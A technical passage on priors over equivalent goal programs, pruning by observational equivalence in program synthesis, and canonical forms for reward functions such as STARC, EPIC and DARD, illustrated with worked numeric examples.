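Most priors give longer texts less weight, but in this grammar, halving the weight for each extra symbol doesn't stop long formulas from dominating as a group. The two formulas of size 1 have a total weight of 1, the ten of size 3 have 1.25, and the 26 of size 4 have 1.625. The total keeps growing because, in the long run, each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas by about five but only halves the weight of each.

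A more natural prior comes from writing formulas at random. The process starts with one blank and fills every blank with c, w, NOT, AND or OR, each with probability 1/5. NOT adds one new blank, and AND and OR each add two. A formula of size n then has probability 1/5ⁿ, and the probabilities of all formulas add up to 1.

Up to size 4, c has one text of size 1 and three of size 3, with a total weight of 1/5 + 3/125 = 28/125. The total for c OR w is 2/125. To find the totals with no limit on size, we can write an equation for each of the 16 functions, grouping its texts by their first symbol, and solve the equations together.

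| Texts that count | c | w | c AND w | c OR w | "Yes" at the wall, after "yes" at the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to size 4 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| One shortest text for each function | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| All, of any size | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.17 |

If we keep only one shortest text for each goal, with its own weight, c is 25 times as probable as c OR w. If we add up the weights of all the texts for each goal, c is only about five times as probable. Duplicates add about a third to the weight of c, but they raise the weight of c OR w to nearly seven times that of its shortest text. Deleting them therefore favours simple goals more strongly than the original prior does.

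The strength of that preference can matter. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which searches for formulas that fit data, compares equal weights for expressions with weights that fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each extra symbol. The falling weights did well on very noisy data, where equal weights did badly. Both weightings rely on a cap on expression size, since equal weights for infinitely many expressions cannot add up to 1.

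### Should a goal get credit for having many texts?

Adding up the weights of merged texts preserves the prior's probabilities, which may be meaningful. Suppose a cook has to get rice, onions and oil, and a grammar joins the three either by "and", so that any order will do, or by "then", so that the order matters. There are six texts of each kind. The six "and" texts all express the same goal, while the six "then" texts express six different goals. If all twelve texts have equal weight, the probability that order matters is 1/2, and adding up the weights of the duplicates keeps it at 1/2. Deleting the duplicates and giving the seven remaining goals equal weights raises it to 6/7.

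Now the cook gets rice, then onions, then oil. If a cook who doesn't care about order is equally likely to use any of the six, this has probability 1/6 under the "and" goal and 1 under the matching "then" goal. The posterior probability that order matters is

- with the duplicates' weight: 1/2, since 6 × 1/6 equals 1 × 1
- without it: 6/7

One trip doesn't show whether order matters, so neither probability has changed. But with ten ingredients there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and an observer who drops the duplicates starts out almost certain that order matters. This belief is an unintended effect of dropping duplicates to save computing time.

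However, the number of texts can depend on arbitrary choices in the grammar. Suppose the designer of the coin-and-wall grammar adds a second name for "touches the coin". Counting texts up to size 4, c now has 12, while w, c AND w, and c OR w have 4 each. If all texts have equal weight, this synonym raises the probability of "yes" for a coin away from the wall from 1/2 to 2/3. If all functions have equal weight instead, the probability stays at 1/2.

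Even when every function gets equal weight, the probabilities still depend on the grammar. If we remove OR, the shortest way to write c OR w is NOT (NOT c AND NOT w), which has six symbols. Only three functions of up to size 4 then fit the record, and the probability of "yes" falls to 1/3. The size limit is also a prior, since it gives zero weight to any function that needs a longer program.

Psychologists have used text-based priors to model how people learn concepts. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) models a learner who considers logical rules built from a grammar, and the model agreed well with how people generalised in several experiments. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same grammar and gives an example of a rule the grammar generates: "feature 3 is 1, and feature 2 is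 0, and true, or false". The "true" and "false" are there for formal reasons and don't affect the concept. The grammar can also swap the two conditions, so the concept gets weight from both texts. The agreement with human judgements supports priors of this general kind, but it doesn't show that people give a concept more weight because it has duplicate texts. Testing that would require two grammars that express the same concepts with different numbers of texts.

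Systems that fit equations to data differ in how they treat equivalent equations. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, remove duplicates from the equations that a language model proposes, then give each remaining form of equation the same prior weight. Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, keep algebraically equivalent formulas as separate candidates, with a prior that favours the shorter ones. They criticise an earlier system, the Bayesian Machine Scientist, for not sampling equivalent formulas, because this may stop the search from reaching related ones. This criticism supports letting a search pass through duplicates, but it doesn't justify believing a formula more because it has many. Their proofs concern whether the posterior settles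 on the right function, and don't cover which of that function's formulas it favours.

Adding up the weights makes sense if the probabilities in the grammar express a real expectation about how goals are put together, as they might for "and" and "then". If someone chose the grammar for convenience, it is better to group the texts first and then weight the functions by a stated rule. Neither method corrects a bad prior. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact weights, their system would return a wrong group only if that group fits every answer and has more prior weight than the right one. In their tests on Python problems, the heaviest group was right far less often than its weight implied, and 34% to 63% of runs, depending on the language model, settled on a wrong program.

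### The coding theorem

In a general-purpose programming language, adding up the probabilities of all the program texts for a goal gives nearly the same answer as using only the shortest text, according to a result from algorithmic information theory.

Suppose we write programs in bits by flipping a coin, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. A program of length n then has weight 2⁻ⁿ. Let P(x) be the total weight of all programs that output x and stop, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest one. P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), since the shortest program is part of the total. The coding theorem, which *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits to Levin, with independent work by Chaitin, adds a limit in the other direction:

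K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + a constant

The constant depends on the language but not on x. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that x might have a high probability because it has many long descriptions. The theorem implies that x must then have a short description as well.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this by constructing the short program.

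1. Run all programs in parallel. Whenever one stops, add its weight to a running total for its output.
2. Whenever the total for an output reaches a new power of two, such as 1/16 or 1/8, give that output a new codeword. The codeword is about one bit longer than −log₂ of the total.
3. The codewords never run out, because the totals for all outputs together cannot exceed 1.
4. To produce x, give this procedure the last codeword that x receives. The procedure itself has a fixed length, which is the constant in the theorem.

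For example, if 1,024 programs of 30 bits each output x, their total weight is 2⁻²⁰. So x also has a program of about 21 bits plus the constant.

This gives limited support for keeping only the shortest text. The constant can be large compared with the lengths of goals in a small grammar, and a constant of 10 bits allows a goal's total probability to be about 1,000 times that of its shortest text. The proof also needs a language that can run other programs and keep a tally, which a grammar of "and" and "then" cannot do. The theorem fails for such a grammar because no constant can cover the gap between the probability of one text and the total. For example, the goal of getting ten ingredients in any order has at least 3,628,800 shortest texts, and this number grows without limit as we add ingredients.

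The theorem applies to observational equivalence, because a goal's verdicts on a finite record form a finite string. The proof does not extend to functional equivalence, because the tally in step 1 would require recognising when two programs compute the same function, which no procedure can do for all programs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also reports a result by Gács that no constant limits the gap between the total and the shortest program for machines that write their output bit by bit and never revise it.

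### Choosing a representative is choosing a prior

A search that returns the shortest text that fits uses a prior implicitly. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) explains that a prior built from a grammar amounts to a preference for short descriptions, because every extra rule multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. The shortest text that fits is therefore also the most probable one under some such prior. A text's length depends on the grammar's vocabulary. In the coin-and-wall grammar, "exactly one of the two holds" takes eight symbols, but it would take three if the grammar had a symbol for "exactly one of".

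A score can favour one program text over another for reasons unrelated to what the agent wants. Davidson's goal generator, for instance, scores a game by 89 features, including the size of the program and whether it contains redundant expressions, so two functionally equivalent games can get different scores. This is reasonable for a system that has to write games people find natural, but an observer who used the scores as prior weights would confuse how well a goal is written with how likely someone is to have it.

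The most probable text can also belong to a goal that isn't the most probable. After the cook's trip, the ordered goal's single text is six times as probable as any text with "and", even though the two goals are equally probable.

Predicting from only the single best candidate can produce much larger errors than averaging the predictions of all candidates by weight. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* shows that if the true model has prior weight w, the upper limit on the total expected error is proportional to 1/w for the single best model and to ln(1/w) for the average. When w = 1/1,000, these factors are 1,000 and about 7. The limits describe worst cases, but the paper gives an example showing that the larger one can't be improved in general. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* concludes that anyone who uses only the best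 model has to choose the candidates and the prior carefully, whereas averaging is less sensitive to a poor choice but takes more computation.

If a system does have to return one member of a group, the prior can help to pick it. Chan and Cotterell group programs by their outputs on N randomly drawn inputs. With 95% confidence, a program f in the same group as the true one is wrong on at most a fraction

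(ln(1/prior weight of f) + ln 20)/N

of further inputs from the same source. With N = 100 and a prior weight of 1/1,000, this is about 10%, and it is lower for members with more prior weight. The guarantee does not cover inputs from another source, such as levels where the coin has moved.

### Reward functions with real numbers

Adding up weights no longer works when an equivalence class is continuous, as it is for rewards that differ by potential shaping. In the two-route world, the rewards x (short route), y (going to B) and z (leaving B) fit the softmax agent whenever y + 0.9z − x = 1. These combinations form a plane, and any single point on it has probability zero. We can't spread probability evenly over the plane either, because the plane is infinite and the total would not be 1. We need a measure, which assigns a probability to each region of the plane.

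A common way to pick a representative is to take the rewards with the smallest sum of squares, here about −0.36, 0.36 and 0.32. These are also the most probable rewards if x, y and z have independent normal priors centred on zero with equal spread. Choosing this representative is therefore equivalent to assuming that rewards are probably small, without stating how strong that assumption is.

Suppose γ drops to 0.5. The long route is then better by 1 − 0.4z, so the agent keeps taking it more often than not only if z is below 2.5. The smallest rewards predict that it will. The whole plane gives a less certain answer:

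| Standard deviation of each reward under the prior | Most probable rewards | Probability that the long route is still better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36, 0.36, 0.32 | 99.5% |
| 10 | −0.36, 0.36, 0.32 | 60% |

An observer who records only the representative cannot tell these two cases apart. The original rewards have z = 10, which would be very surprising under the first prior but not under the second.

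The measure also depends on how someone writes the goal. Yuh and colleagues put a standard normal prior on coefficients that can be positive or negative. Suppose a language model proposes a straight line through the origin twice, once as y = ax and once as y = x/b. Apart from the flat and vertical lines, these are the same family, so a search should merge them. But the probability that the slope is steeper than 2 in either direction is about 5% if a has the standard normal prior and about 38% if b has it. A search that merges the formulas also keeps the prior of whichever one it keeps, so merging them safely requires a prior on the slope itself.

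## Experiments on pruning: how much search is saved, and what can be lost

Merging goals can distort their probabilities, but it saves computing time. A search builds large goal programs out of small ones, so discarding one small duplicate also removes every larger program that would have contained it. For the same reason, discarding a small program that was not a duplicate can lose many larger programs that the search should have kept.

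### Building programs from the bottom up

Most searches that prune in this way use bottom-up enumeration. They keep a bank of programs and repeat these steps for size 1, size 2, and so on:

1. Build every program of the current size whose parts are all in the bank.
2. Run each new program on all the recorded inputs.
3. If the bank already holds a program with the same outputs, discard the new one. Otherwise, add it to the bank.
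4. Stop if the outputs are the desired ones.

In the game level where the coin always lies at the end wall, the search first adds the formula c ("touches the coin") to the bank. It discards the second formula, w ("is at the end wall"), because w has the same verdicts as c on the record. At size 2 it adds NOT c. At size 3 it builds NOT NOT c, c AND c, and c OR c, and discards all three. At size 4 it builds four formulas and keeps "c AND NOT c", which is always false, and "c OR NOT c", which is always true.

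The search has now built 10 formulas instead of 40 and found all four possible patterns of verdicts. The difference grows with formula size. The grammar has 114 formulas of size 5, but the search builds only four of them, and discards those too.

### Why no solution is lost on the recorded inputs

*Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2026) proves that even with this pruning, for every program p in the grammar, the bank eventually contains a program that is no larger than p and has the same outputs on the recorded inputs.

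The proof is by induction on program size. If p is an atom, the search either keeps it or already has an equivalent atom. If p is larger, it combines smaller programs, as in "p₁ AND p₂". If the claim holds for all smaller programs, the bank contains programs q₁ and q₂ that are equivalent to p₁ and p₂ and no larger, so the search builds "q₁ AND q₂". The output of AND depends only on the outputs of its two sides, so this program has the same outputs as p. The search either adds it to the bank or already has an equivalent program that is no larger. Therefore, if p is a solution, the search finds a solution no larger than p.

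The argument requires the equivalence to be a congruence, meaning that replacing a part with an equivalent part must give an equivalent whole. Meyer and Tepe (2025), in *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, show what happens without this property. If x and y are equivalent but op(x) and op(y) are not, a search that keeps x and discards y can never build op(y), even though the bank contains nothing equivalent to it.

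Careless bookkeeping can invalidate the proof even when the equivalence is sound. Kudasov describes a search that used a single table of outputs for whole programs and their parts. After trying x as a whole program, the search treated x as a duplicate when it came up as a part, so it never reached x·x. Matricon and colleagues compare only programs that can fill the same place in the grammar, since a program that returns a number can't replace one that returns text.

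A more serious difficulty is that the parts of a program may run on different inputs from the whole. Johnson, Reynolds and colleagues (2024), in *The SemGuS Toolkit*, point this out for programs that change their variables as they run. One of their tasks is to multiply x by y through repeated addition. The result r starts at 0, and a loop performs "r ← r + x" a total of y times. At the start of the program, "r ← r + x" has the same effect as "r ← x", because r is 0. A search that compares the two only there will keep the shorter "r ← x" and discard "r ← r + x", which the loop needs because r is no longer 0 on the second pass. Johnson and colleagues say that how to prune such programs in their general framework is an open question.

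Goals about the order of events have the same problem. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by comparing formulas at every position in a sequence, not just at the start. Its tool, BOLT, searches for a temporal-logic formula that is true of one set of recorded sequences and false of another. Suppose the only sequence is "nothing, coffee, mail". The formulas "coffee" and "mail" are both false at the start, but "next, coffee" is true there and "next, mail" is false. BOLT therefore gives each formula a characteristic table, which records whether it holds from each position of each sequence onwards. The row for "coffee" is 0, 1, 0 and the row for "mail" is 0, 0, 1, so BOLT keeps both.

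*Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* does something similar for loops. It compares loop bodies in every context that can arise when some program in the grammar runs on the recorded input. For the list 1, 2, 4, "add the next number to the total" and "double the total and add one" both produce the running totals 1, 3 and 7, so the method puts them in the same class.

When goals are inferred from behaviour, pruning can lose solutions in another way. The proof covers solutions that can be recognised from their outputs on the recorded inputs, but a reward function explains behaviour only if it also makes the alternatives less attractive. In the two-route world, rewards that give 9.5 for the short route instead of 8 agree with the original rewards on every recorded step. If the search finds them first, it discards the original rewards, which are the ones that explain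 the long route. To avoid this, the search has to run each reward program on every step the agent could have taken, not just the recorded ones.

### Why merging by behaviour must wait for finished programs

Merging all goals that lead to the same policy is unsafe, because behavioural equivalence is not a congruence. Applying the same operator to two equivalent goals can produce goals that lead to different policies, even if the original two differ only by potential shaping or positive scaling. Suppose the grammar has an operator that caps every reward at 8.5 and another that adds 1.5 to the reward for the short route. At γ = 0.9 they have the following effects.

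| Goal (rewards for short route, going to B, leaving B) | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (8, 0, 10) | 8 | 9 | long |
| Shaped (8, 9, 0) | 8 | 9 | long |
| Doubled (16, 0, 20) | 16 | 18 | long |
| Original, capped at 8.5 | 8 | 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65 | short |
| Shaped, capped at 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | long |
| Original, with 1.5 added to the short route | 9.5 | 9 | short |
| Doubled, with 1.5 added to the short route | 17.5 | 18 | long |

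The first three goals are behaviourally equivalent, so the search would keep only one. If it kept the doubled goal, it could still build "doubled, with 1.5 added", which takes the long route, but not "original, with 1.5 added", which takes the short one.

How much damage this does depends on which operators the grammar has.

| Operator | Two goals that differ by shaping | Two goals that differ by positive scaling |
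|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | remain equivalent | remain equivalent |
| Add another reward function | remain equivalent | can come apart |
| Cap rewards at a fixed level | can come apart | can come apart |
| Count only rewards for steps from A | can come apart | remain equivalent |

Shaping still preserves behaviour after addition because the sum contains the shaping terms unchanged. It doesn't after the last operator, because the terms cancel only along a whole path. If only steps from A count, the long route is worth 0 under the original goal and 9 under the shaped goal.

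So if a grammar can only form weighted sums of rewards and the discount factor is fixed, a search could safely merge shaped copies while it builds goals. It could even merge parts that give a softmax agent the same complete policy, since these differ only by shaping and successor redistribution, and sums built from them differ only in the same ways. It could not safely merge parts that merely give an optimal agent the same policy. Doubling a goal, for example, leaves its optimal policy unchanged but changes the compromise when that goal is combined with another in a weighted sum.

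In a richer grammar, merging goal programs by behaviour is safe only once they are finished and no operator will change them further. The search can compare parts by their outputs while it builds, then compare finished goals by the policies they produce. Comparing policies shortens the list of answers, but it saves no planning if the search must run a planner on each finished goal to find its policy.

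### How many programs pruning removes

The effect is easiest to measure by counting programs. The table gives three small examples.

| Programs counted | In the grammar | With different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing, nested one level | 80 | 15 |
| Text editing, nested two levels | 599,680 | 1,023 |
| Arithmetic, nested up to two levels | 885 | 29 |
| Arithmetic, nested up to three levels | 1,566,453 | at most 870 |
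| Conference names, size 4 | 64 | 6 |
| Conference names, size 7 | 4,352 | 119 |

The text-editing example is from *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, which introduced the Probe system in 2020. The task is to remove angle brackets from a text, using four atoms and two operators, one that joins two texts and one that replaces part of a text. Pruning reduces the number of programs by a factor of about five at the first level and nearly 600 at the second. The second factor is larger because each replacement has three parts, and pruning leaves fewer choices for each.

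The arithmetic language is Kudasov's, with x, 0, 1, addition and multiplication. The counts in the table come from working out the formulas by hand. Kudasov gives two figures for the number of distinct behaviours at the third level, "a few dozen" and thousands, and the counts fall between them.

In the last example, from Meyer and Tepe, the task is to turn "POPL_Conference" into "POPL" and "Rennes_City" into "Rennes", and the record has four such pairs. All three examples have very few recorded inputs. With more inputs, two programs are less likely to agree on all of them, as Bathie and colleagues point out for long or numerous sequences. A search with a lot of data therefore prunes less but also makes fewer risky merges.

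BOLT provides a measurement on a larger scale. Above about size 8 there are too many temporal formulas to list, so BOLT stops using "next" and "until" and only joins the formulas it already has with AND and OR. From then on, only a formula's verdict at the start of each sequence matters, so BOLT can merge formulas whose starting verdicts match on every sequence. Over 780 tasks, this reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.54 on average (standard deviation 5.46, range 1.09 to 48.22). BOLT had already removed formulas with identical tables, and these figures don't include the savings from that earlier step.

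The result also shows how the programs a search may merge depend on the operators it can still apply to them. While "next" is available, BOLT has to compare whole tables. When only AND and OR remain, it only needs to compare the first column, and for finished goals it only needs to compare the policies.

### How much time pruning saves

It is harder to find out how much time this saves, because researchers rarely compare pruning with no pruning. All ten program-synthesis systems that Meyer and Tepe review use observational equivalence in some form, and so do all the algorithms that Matricon and colleagues test. Probe solved 91 of 140 problems within ten minutes, against 44 for ordinary bottom-up search, but both prune. The difference is due to Probe's method of predicting which operators will be useful.

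Kudasov's timings have the same limitation. They compare a search that draws every part of a program from one shared, pruned bank with a search that prunes afresh each time it needs a part. The shared bank was 9 to 99 times as fast on six of eight difficult targets, such as x⁷. These are single runs, and Kudasov stresses that the ratios depend on where each target comes in the search order. The shared bank builds long chains of multiplications first, so it reaches (1 + x)⁴ only as its 243,158th program, after 1.99 seconds. The other search reaches it as its 1,061st, after 0.14 seconds. For (1 + x)⁵, the shared bank ran out of time after 30 seconds, while the other search took 6.58.

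Probe's example shows that search order also matters, and that pruning can't make up for a poor order. On a version of the angle-bracket task, a search by levels of nesting failed after 20 minutes and a search by size succeeded in one second, although both pruned.

Comparisons in symbolic regression, the search for formulas that fit data, come closer to isolating the effect of duplicates. The most successful method in this field is genetic programming, which alters and recombines the best formulas found so far. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) cites an earlier finding that up to 60% of the formulas such a search visits are equivalent to ones it has already visited. The paper's program, SymRegg, stores its formulas in an e-graph and evaluates a new one only if no equivalent formula in the e-graph has already been evaluated.

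The SymRegg paper reports tests on four datasets, with 30 runs for each setting. A simple genetic program without an e-graph often needed ten times as many evaluations as SymRegg to reach the same accuracy. The paper describes this program as equivalent to SymRegg without the e-graph, but the two also select formulas and fit their numerical constants differently, so merging may not account for the whole difference. Fewer evaluations also don't guarantee a shorter running time. SymRegg took between 53 and 120 seconds on average, while Operon, a highly tuned genetic program with no e-graph, took between one and four seconds.

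*Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (Olivetti de França and Kronberger, 2025) provides a closer comparison. It tests another program, eggp, against an ordinary genetic program built with the same software library, on 21 datasets. The main difference is that eggp uses an e-graph to avoid formulas it has already visited. On a measure of how reliably a program reaches high accuracy, with a maximum of 1, the simpler version of eggp averaged 0.52 on 12 benchmark datasets, against 0.46 for the ordinary program. On nine real-world datasets, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. The e-graph added little to the running time. The improvement is modest, which suggests that duplicates are only part of what slows these searches down.

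Exhaustive symbolic regression, an older method by Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, lists every formula up to a maximum size. To test how well avoiding repeats works on its own, Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger drew formulas at random from such a list, without drawing the same one twice. This did slightly better than SymRegg, although it didn't use the results of earlier formulas to choose later ones. It was also allowed more attempts at fitting the constants in each formula. This approach is only possible for short formulas, and the longest in these tests had 12 symbols.

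AutoML-Zero, a Google system from 2020 that evolved machine-learning algorithms, used a check that needed less computation. It ran each new algorithm on a few examples, reduced the results to a short code, or hash, and looked for an earlier algorithm with the same hash. If there was one, AutoML-Zero reused its score instead of doing a full evaluation. It kept the new algorithm's text, so the search could still alter it and build on it later.

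### What a new observation does to a discarded program

The proof that pruning loses no solution applies only to the inputs recorded at the time. In the coin-and-wall game, the bank contains c, NOT c, "c AND NOT c" and "c OR NOT c". Suppose the observer now records a level where the agent touches a coin away from the wall, and the correct verdict is "no". The goal w fits the whole record, but the search discarded it at size 1. None of the four formulas in the bank fits, and neither does any larger formula the search can build from them, because they all depend on c alone.

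Keeping a list of discarded programs is not enough to fix this. The list would contain "w" but would lack "NOT w" and "c AND NOT w", because the search never built them.

One remedy is to search again with the larger record. Johnson and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a checker looks for an input on which the proposed program fails, adds it to the examples and restarts the search. In the game, the first search builds 14 formulas up to size 5. The second builds 42 because it has to distinguish three situations instead of two. The two searches build 56 in total, still far fewer than the 154 in the grammar.

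Meyer and Tepe use this by deliberately starting with classes that are too coarse. In the conference example, their first search compares programs only by what they do to "POPL_Conference". It soon finds a program that deletes "_Conference", but this program fails on "Rennes_City". The second search compares programs on both inputs and finds a solution. Together, the two searches consider only 39 programs, whereas ordinary pruning leaves 119 at size 7 alone. Some of this saving comes from two other techniques. Their method discards programs whose output doesn't contain the desired text, and the second search treats the failed program as a building block of size 1.

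Searching again works well if someone can point out that the answer is wrong. A person who wants a text-editing program can check its output and report a mistake, but an observer of an agent may not find out that c was the wrong goal until the coin has moved and the agent has done something unexpected.

Another remedy is to keep every member of each class in a compact form, such as a tree automaton. A tree automaton has a state for each class and a list of entries for building members of one class from members of others. In the game, one entry puts c in the class "true exactly when both hold", and another puts w there. A third entry states that applying NOT to any member of that class gives a member of the class "true exactly when neither holds". With the two original situations, 4 classes and 38 entries describe every formula of every size.

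When the new level arrives, c and w get different verdicts and move into different classes. Each old class splits in two, giving 8 classes and 138 entries. If the observer later records the agent at the wall without a coin, there are 16 classes and 530 entries. Nothing is lost, but the automaton grows with each added distinction.

*Presynthesis* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this tradeoff. In its example, a program takes a binary number x and changes it in two steps, each of which adds 1, adds 2, doubles or quadruples the number. There are 16 such programs, and in the record the correct output for 1 is 6. If the classes track only the last binary digit of each result, 12 programs remain possible. If they track the last two digits, only 4x + 2 and 2(x + 2) remain, but the automaton is larger and much of it is irrelevant. Both programs turn 1 into 6, so an ordinary bank would keep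 only one of them. The automaton keeps both, and a second example, in which 2 becomes 10, shows that 4x + 2 is correct.

To avoid building a large automaton for each task, Dong and colleagues build one in advance that covers all the inputs of interest. For each new example, they extract only the part consistent with that example. They report that as they made the classes finer, pruning time stayed low and total search time kept falling. The automaton takes a lot of memory, so they expect people to run it on a shared server.

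The most cautious remedy is to merge only programs that are provably equal, using normal forms or an e-graph with valid rules. No later observation can separate such programs, so the search never has to split a class. This lets eggp, by Olivetti de França and Kronberger, save its e-graph to a file and load it for a new search, even one with additional operators. However, this approach prunes less, since c and w remain separate however often they agree. SymRegg and eggp also miss some equal formulas because they apply their rules only once after each new formula, to stop the e-graph from growing too fast.

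For the game, the number of formulas that each method has to build up to size 5 is as follows.

| Method | With two situations recorded | When the third arrives | When the fourth arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 154 | none | none |
| Merge if outputs agree on the record, and search again each time | 14 | 42 more | 64 more |
| Merge only if functionally equivalent | 64 | none | none |

Searching again takes less work than the cautious method if at most one new situation arrives (56 against 64), and more if both do (120 against 64). The numbers would differ in a larger grammar, but the choice would still depend on how often new observations separate goals that previously produced the same behaviour. Anyone predicting an agent in many unfamiliar environments should expect this to happen often.

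The choice also affects the probabilities. If a search has merged c with w and given c their combined prior weight, it has to divide that weight again when the new level separates them. It can't do this from a bank that holds only c and the total. With a tree automaton it can, because the automaton can still reconstruct every text in each class, so the weights can be added up separately.

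## Canonical forms for reward functions: the formulas and how well they work

If a search has listed 10,000 reward functions, finding duplicates by testing whether potential shaping turns one into another takes about 50 million pairwise checks. Converting each function to a canonical form takes 10,000 conversions, after which duplicates are identical. Researchers have proposed several canonical forms since 2020, which differ in the kinds of change they remove and the information they require about the environment.

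### Subtracting the value of a policy

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a form called value-adjusted levelling. Pick any policy, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. Then replace the reward for each state and action with

expected value of [R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s)]

where the expectation covers the next states that can follow. In the two-route world, take the policy that always chooses the long route. Under the original rewards, V is 9 at A and 10 at B. Under the rewards shaped by Φ(B) = 10, it is 9 at A and 0 at B.

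| Step | Original reward | Levelled | Shaped reward | Levelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | 8 − 9 = −1 | 8 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Going to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 0 |
| Leaving B | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Both reward functions become −1 for the short route and 0 for the other two steps. A levelled reward measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy, and the short route is worse by 1.

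Shaping disappears because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the shaping terms. Successor redistribution disappears because the formula takes an expected value, so the three couriers who lose one parcel in ten all get the same levelled rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same levelled form exactly when they differ only by shaping, successor redistribution, or both.

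The result depends on the policy. If the policy picks a route at random, V(A) is 8.5, and the levelled rewards are −0.5 for the short route and 0.5 for going to B. Any policy works, but it must be the same for every candidate in a search. In a large environment, one can train a neural network to estimate V from sampled behaviour, without knowing the transition probabilities.

### The smallest rewards in the class

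Another option is the member of the class with the smallest sum of squares, which in the two-route world is again about −0.36, 0.36 and 0.32. This member is always unique, because the class is a flat surface and a flat surface has only one point nearest to zero. The smallest-norm form in *STARC* minimises over both shaping and successor redistribution.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, arrive at a closely related form through an analogy with physics. They treat shaping as the gradient of the potential, and define a matching divergence for each state. If all states and steps have equal weight, the divergence is

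(sum of rewards for steps out of s) − γ × (sum of rewards for steps into s)

They prove that every class of reward functions that differ by shaping has exactly one member whose divergence is zero everywhere, and that this is the member with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-route world the potential of the exit is fixed at zero, so only A and B have to balance:

- at A: −0.356 + 0.356 = 0
- at B: 0.320 − 0.9 × 0.356 = 0

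The original rewards have a divergence of 8 at A and 10 at B. The potential Φ that removes this divergence is the solution to a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state. Here, Φ(A) = 8.36 and Φ(B) = 9.68, and the shaping term built from Φ is subtracted from the original rewards.

The divergence-free form requires a list of the possible steps, but not their probabilities. It does not remove differences due to redistribution, so the three couriers remain different.

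### Averaging over other steps

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted a comparison that does not depend on the dynamics at all. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), uses the canonical reward

R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, over all actions and all next states, and M is the average of m over all states. Shaping changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant. The two m terms therefore cancel the shaping, and the last term cancels the constant. One has to choose how much weight each state and action gets in the averages.

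The averages include steps that can't happen. For example, in a world with two rooms, the agent gets 4 for moving from room 1 to room 2 and 0 for everything else. In room 1 it can stay or switch rooms, but in room 2 both actions take it back to room 1. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, m is 2 for room 1 and 0 for room 2, and M is 1. If a second reward function is the same except that it gives 100 for the impossible step of staying in room 2, m for room 2 becomes 50 and M becomes 26.

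| Possible step | Reward | EPIC, first function | EPIC, second function | DARD, first function | DARD, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | −1.1 | −23.6 | −1.1 | −23.6 |
| Room 1 to room 2 | 4 | 1.1 | 23.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Room 2 to room 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −71.6 | 0 | 0 |

The two functions give the same reward for everything the agent can do, but their EPIC forms differ on every step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) argues that this is a serious problem for rewards learned from data. A home robot's movements never include teleporting across the room, so a neural network trained on them gives that step an arbitrary reward.

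Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), averages over states that can come next:

R(s,a,s') + expected value of [γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')]

Here A is a random action, S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. The steps from s to S' and from s' to S'' are therefore possible, but the last term can still involve an impossible step, because it pairs S' with S'' and S'' may not be able to follow S'. For staying in room 1, S' and S'' can both be room 2, so the reward of 100 enters the last column of the table.

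Skalse and colleagues raise a different objection, that DARD's form can leave the shaping class of the original reward, as it does in the two-room example. If shaping had produced the DARD form of the first function, the potential would have to be 11 in room 1 to explain the change from 0 to −1.1, and 10 in room 2 to explain the change from 4 to 2. The reward for returning to room 1 would then change by 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1, but it doesn't change. All shaped copies of a reward still have the same DARD form, but Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that this form ranks policies as the original reward does, or that only shaped copies share it.

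Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible steps because a step that is impossible in training may become possible where the agent is later used. Whether this is wise depends on where the reward comes from. A goal program that someone wrote as a formula gives a meaningful reward for a step that nobody has seen, but a trained network often doesn't.

### From canonical forms to distances

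Two learned reward functions are rarely exactly equivalent, so researchers also want to know how far apart they are. STARC metrics divide each canonical reward by its norm, a measure of its overall size, before computing the distance between them, so that differences in scale don't count.

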